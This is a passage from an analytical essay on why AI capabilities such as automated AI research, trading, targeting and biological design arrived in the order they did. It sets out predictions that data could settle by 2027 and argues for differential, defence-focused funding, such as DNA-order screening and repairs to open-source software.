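The rules view does best, but five of its eight successes come from pairs that include biological design. Among the ten other pairs, rules get three right and three wrong, quick payoff gets two right and four wrong, and the buyer question can't separate any. The scores explain fairly well why biological design has come last, but they are almost useless for ordering the other capabilities.

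### Weights, definitions and hindsight

AI research came into use fifth, but it ranks first or joint first however the questions are weighted, because it has the highest possible score on every one. This ranking holds even if the steps between 0, 1 and 2 are unequal, whereas the totals require equal steps.

Automated AI research came late because it required models that could write good code. The table's technical question is a poor measure of that, since general-purpose models hardly existed before 2020. A better question would be when the necessary methods became available. Trading programs needed only arithmetic on prices. Computers became much better at recognising faces and objects in drone footage after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Finding flaws and automating research mostly had to wait for the code-writing models of the 2020s, and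 biological agents still need laboratory work. With this question, the technical view gets 13 pairs right, ties two and gets none wrong.

The order in which these capabilities arrived would be strong evidence for a technical explanation if someone had used that explanation to predict the order in 1985. Now that the dates are known, it's easy to pick a technical advance that fits each one. Governments and companies also paid for the research behind those advances, so the technical explanation isn't independent of funding. A fair test would need estimates of what each capability would have cost to build in each year, and nobody has compiled them.

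How each capability is defined can change the observed order. Counting the navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, would put military targeting ahead of trading. The selling programs of 1987 followed fixed rules and did not learn. If they count as automated trading, then fuzzers, which have found software flaws by brute force since around 1990, arguably count as automated flaw-finding. That would move flaw-finding from fourth place to second.

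The result also depends on which cases are included. All six are well known, and most are well documented because someone bought them or was harmed by them. A capability that no funder wanted may have left no trace, so it can't appear in the table as evidence that funders decide. Adding consumer products would also change the result. Nudification apps would score highly on the first three questions, and they spread within a few years of the image models they rely on, so including them would improve those questions' record.

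The scores also don't measure how much harm each capability could do. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes skill at AI development, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if existing practices continue. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions, and a purely financial loss of $100 billion is a much lower bar than a million deaths. The panel also held AI developers largely responsible for the risks and judged users and the public the most vulnerable to them, so the people best placed to slow the research loop aren't the most vulnerable.

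The table is more useful for looking ahead. Automated AI research has a quick payoff and rich buyers, it comes with general-purpose models, and no known law forbids it, so none of the listed factors is likely to slow its spread. Biological design is at the other extreme, with only its technical score seeming likely to rise soon. That might still be enough for a group that doesn't need profit or permission.

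### Predictions to the end of 2027

The views make different predictions about four questions that data could settle by the end of 2027.

| Question | Funders decide | Customers decide | Technical progress decides | Rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If coding revenue stops growing, will AI research automation slow? | Only when investors' reserves run low | Yes, within about a year | Barely | Only if companies or governments agree to slow it |
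| Will chatbots help novices with laboratory work on viruses? | Little, without dedicated funding | Mainly on tasks that drug companies pay for | Yes, clearly | Yes with downloadable models, much less with filtered ones |
| Which British financial firms will first give AI agents broad autonomy? | Those that trade with their own money | Those whose clients want it | All kinds at about the same time | Very few until regulators set limits |
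| If Congress grants much less than the Pentagon asked for autonomy, will investment in autonomous weapons hold up? | Yes | No, it will fall within a year | It hardly matters, because other armies will deploy them anyway | It depends on export and purchasing rules |

Evidence on the first question will come from Anthropic's quarterly accounts, which it now has to publish, and METR's measurements of time horizons, which will presumably continue. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, public models will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. If the doubling time rises to eight months, they will reach only about 76 hours. A result near 76 hours after a year of flat coding revenue would favour the customer view, while a result near 270 hours would favour either of its first two rivals, which Anthropic's cash balance would help distinguish. METR warns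 that its measurements are getting harder to make, so this evidence could become less reliable by then.

Answering the laboratory question requires repeating the Active Site trial with 2027 models, with one group using chatbots with safeguards, another using downloadable models and a third using only the internet. In 2025 the chatbot group did no better than the internet group on the core tasks. If downloadable models produce a clear improvement in the new trial, the lack of buyers will not have stopped the capability from arriving.

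The Bank of England could settle the third question by repeating its October survey and publishing the results by type of firm. In 2026 only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy, so even a modest rise should be visible. But firms that trade with their own money have the least reason to answer candidly.

For autonomous weapons, the test would use Congress's final appropriation for fiscal 2027 and Crunchbase's investment total for the following year. The customer view is more likely to be right here, since venture money seems to have followed the prospect of large contracts in the past. If Congress grants the full request, though, the test won't be possible.

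### Can money change the order?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an answer in 2002 called differential technological development. He thought it was usually unrealistic to stop a dangerous technology for good, but people can try to delay it while speeding up technologies that protect against it. For example, a vaccine platform is much more useful if it exists before an engineered pandemic than if it arrives a year later.

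*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a principle for funders and governments. It describes three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies, such as a method for stopping a chatbot from giving harmful advice, make a risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies, such as software patches, protect people from it. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, do the same job with less risk. The principle only works if someone can predict which technologies will cause harm and change their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

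Some funding already fits this logic. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI with human intentions. That October, Valthos, a start-up that builds software to detect biological threats, raised $30 million from OpenAI and two venture firms. OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised $25 billion the same month for medical research as well as protection against AI risks, but didn't say how it would divide the money.

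Apart from the foundation's promise, these sums are tiny compared with spending on model development. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models, which implies a little over $100 billion a year on development. Valthos's $30 million would cover less than three hours of that spending.

Investors could in theory do more by attaching conditions to the larger sums, but new shareholders at Anthropic have little power to do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and that the founders control 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally. This structure could protect safety work from impatient shareholders, but it would also stop shareholders from insisting on more of it.

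Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have more influence. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through their cloud marketplaces, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts what Anthropic owes them for computing at $269 billion or more. They could require an outside safety test before selling a model. But they earn more the longer a model runs, and all three sell competing models, so it's hard to see them as neutral.

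Conditions can also reward the wrong behavior. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of human-level AI to $100 billion in profits. They argue that such a contractual threshold may encourage a company to be vague about what its models can do. A safety condition would have the same weakness if the company did its own testing, which is a good reason to pay for independent evaluators.

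Delaying the research loop would take more than one company. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. That is understandable, since customers without long contracts could move to a rival within weeks. It also means a single cautious investor can achieve very little.

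### Where a small fund could matter

The main objection to differential development is that general-purpose models have a much larger effect than any targeted fund. Every new model improves both attack and defence, so spending a few million dollars on one side would barely change the balance between them.

The objection holds for skills that the models supply themselves. Suppose a dangerous software skill needs 40 units of work and general-purpose models contribute 20 a year, so it arrives after two years. A protective program needs 50 units and also gets 20 a year, so it arrives six months later. A defensive fund could make both arrive at the same time by adding 5 units a year to the protective program. But if half of the fund's work also helps attackers, the dangerous skill arrives sooner too, and the fund has to add more than 13 units a year to close the gap.

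Now suppose models hardly help with the protective measure, such as having people review software patches or fitting better air filters in hospitals. It needs only 10 units, but the models contribute 1 a year, so it would take ten years. Adding 4 units a year finishes it in two years, and almost none of that work helps an attacker. The fund spends slightly less than the 5 units in the first case, but the measure arrives eight years sooner instead of six months.

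The numbers are invented, but the difference is probably real. AI companies will keep improving models' ability to find flaws whether or not a charity pays for it, while many of the volunteers who repair open-source software will stay unpaid unless someone funds them. Replacing old cryptography in hospitals, checking orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling good masks also depend on someone choosing to fund them. These jobs protect people who aren't customers, so neither venture funds nor AI companies have much reason to pay for them, and a patient grant-maker could have an unusually large effect.

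DARPA's unspent repair prizes suggest that a defensive fund may need to pay hospitals and water companies to install protections, as well as pay engineers to invent them.
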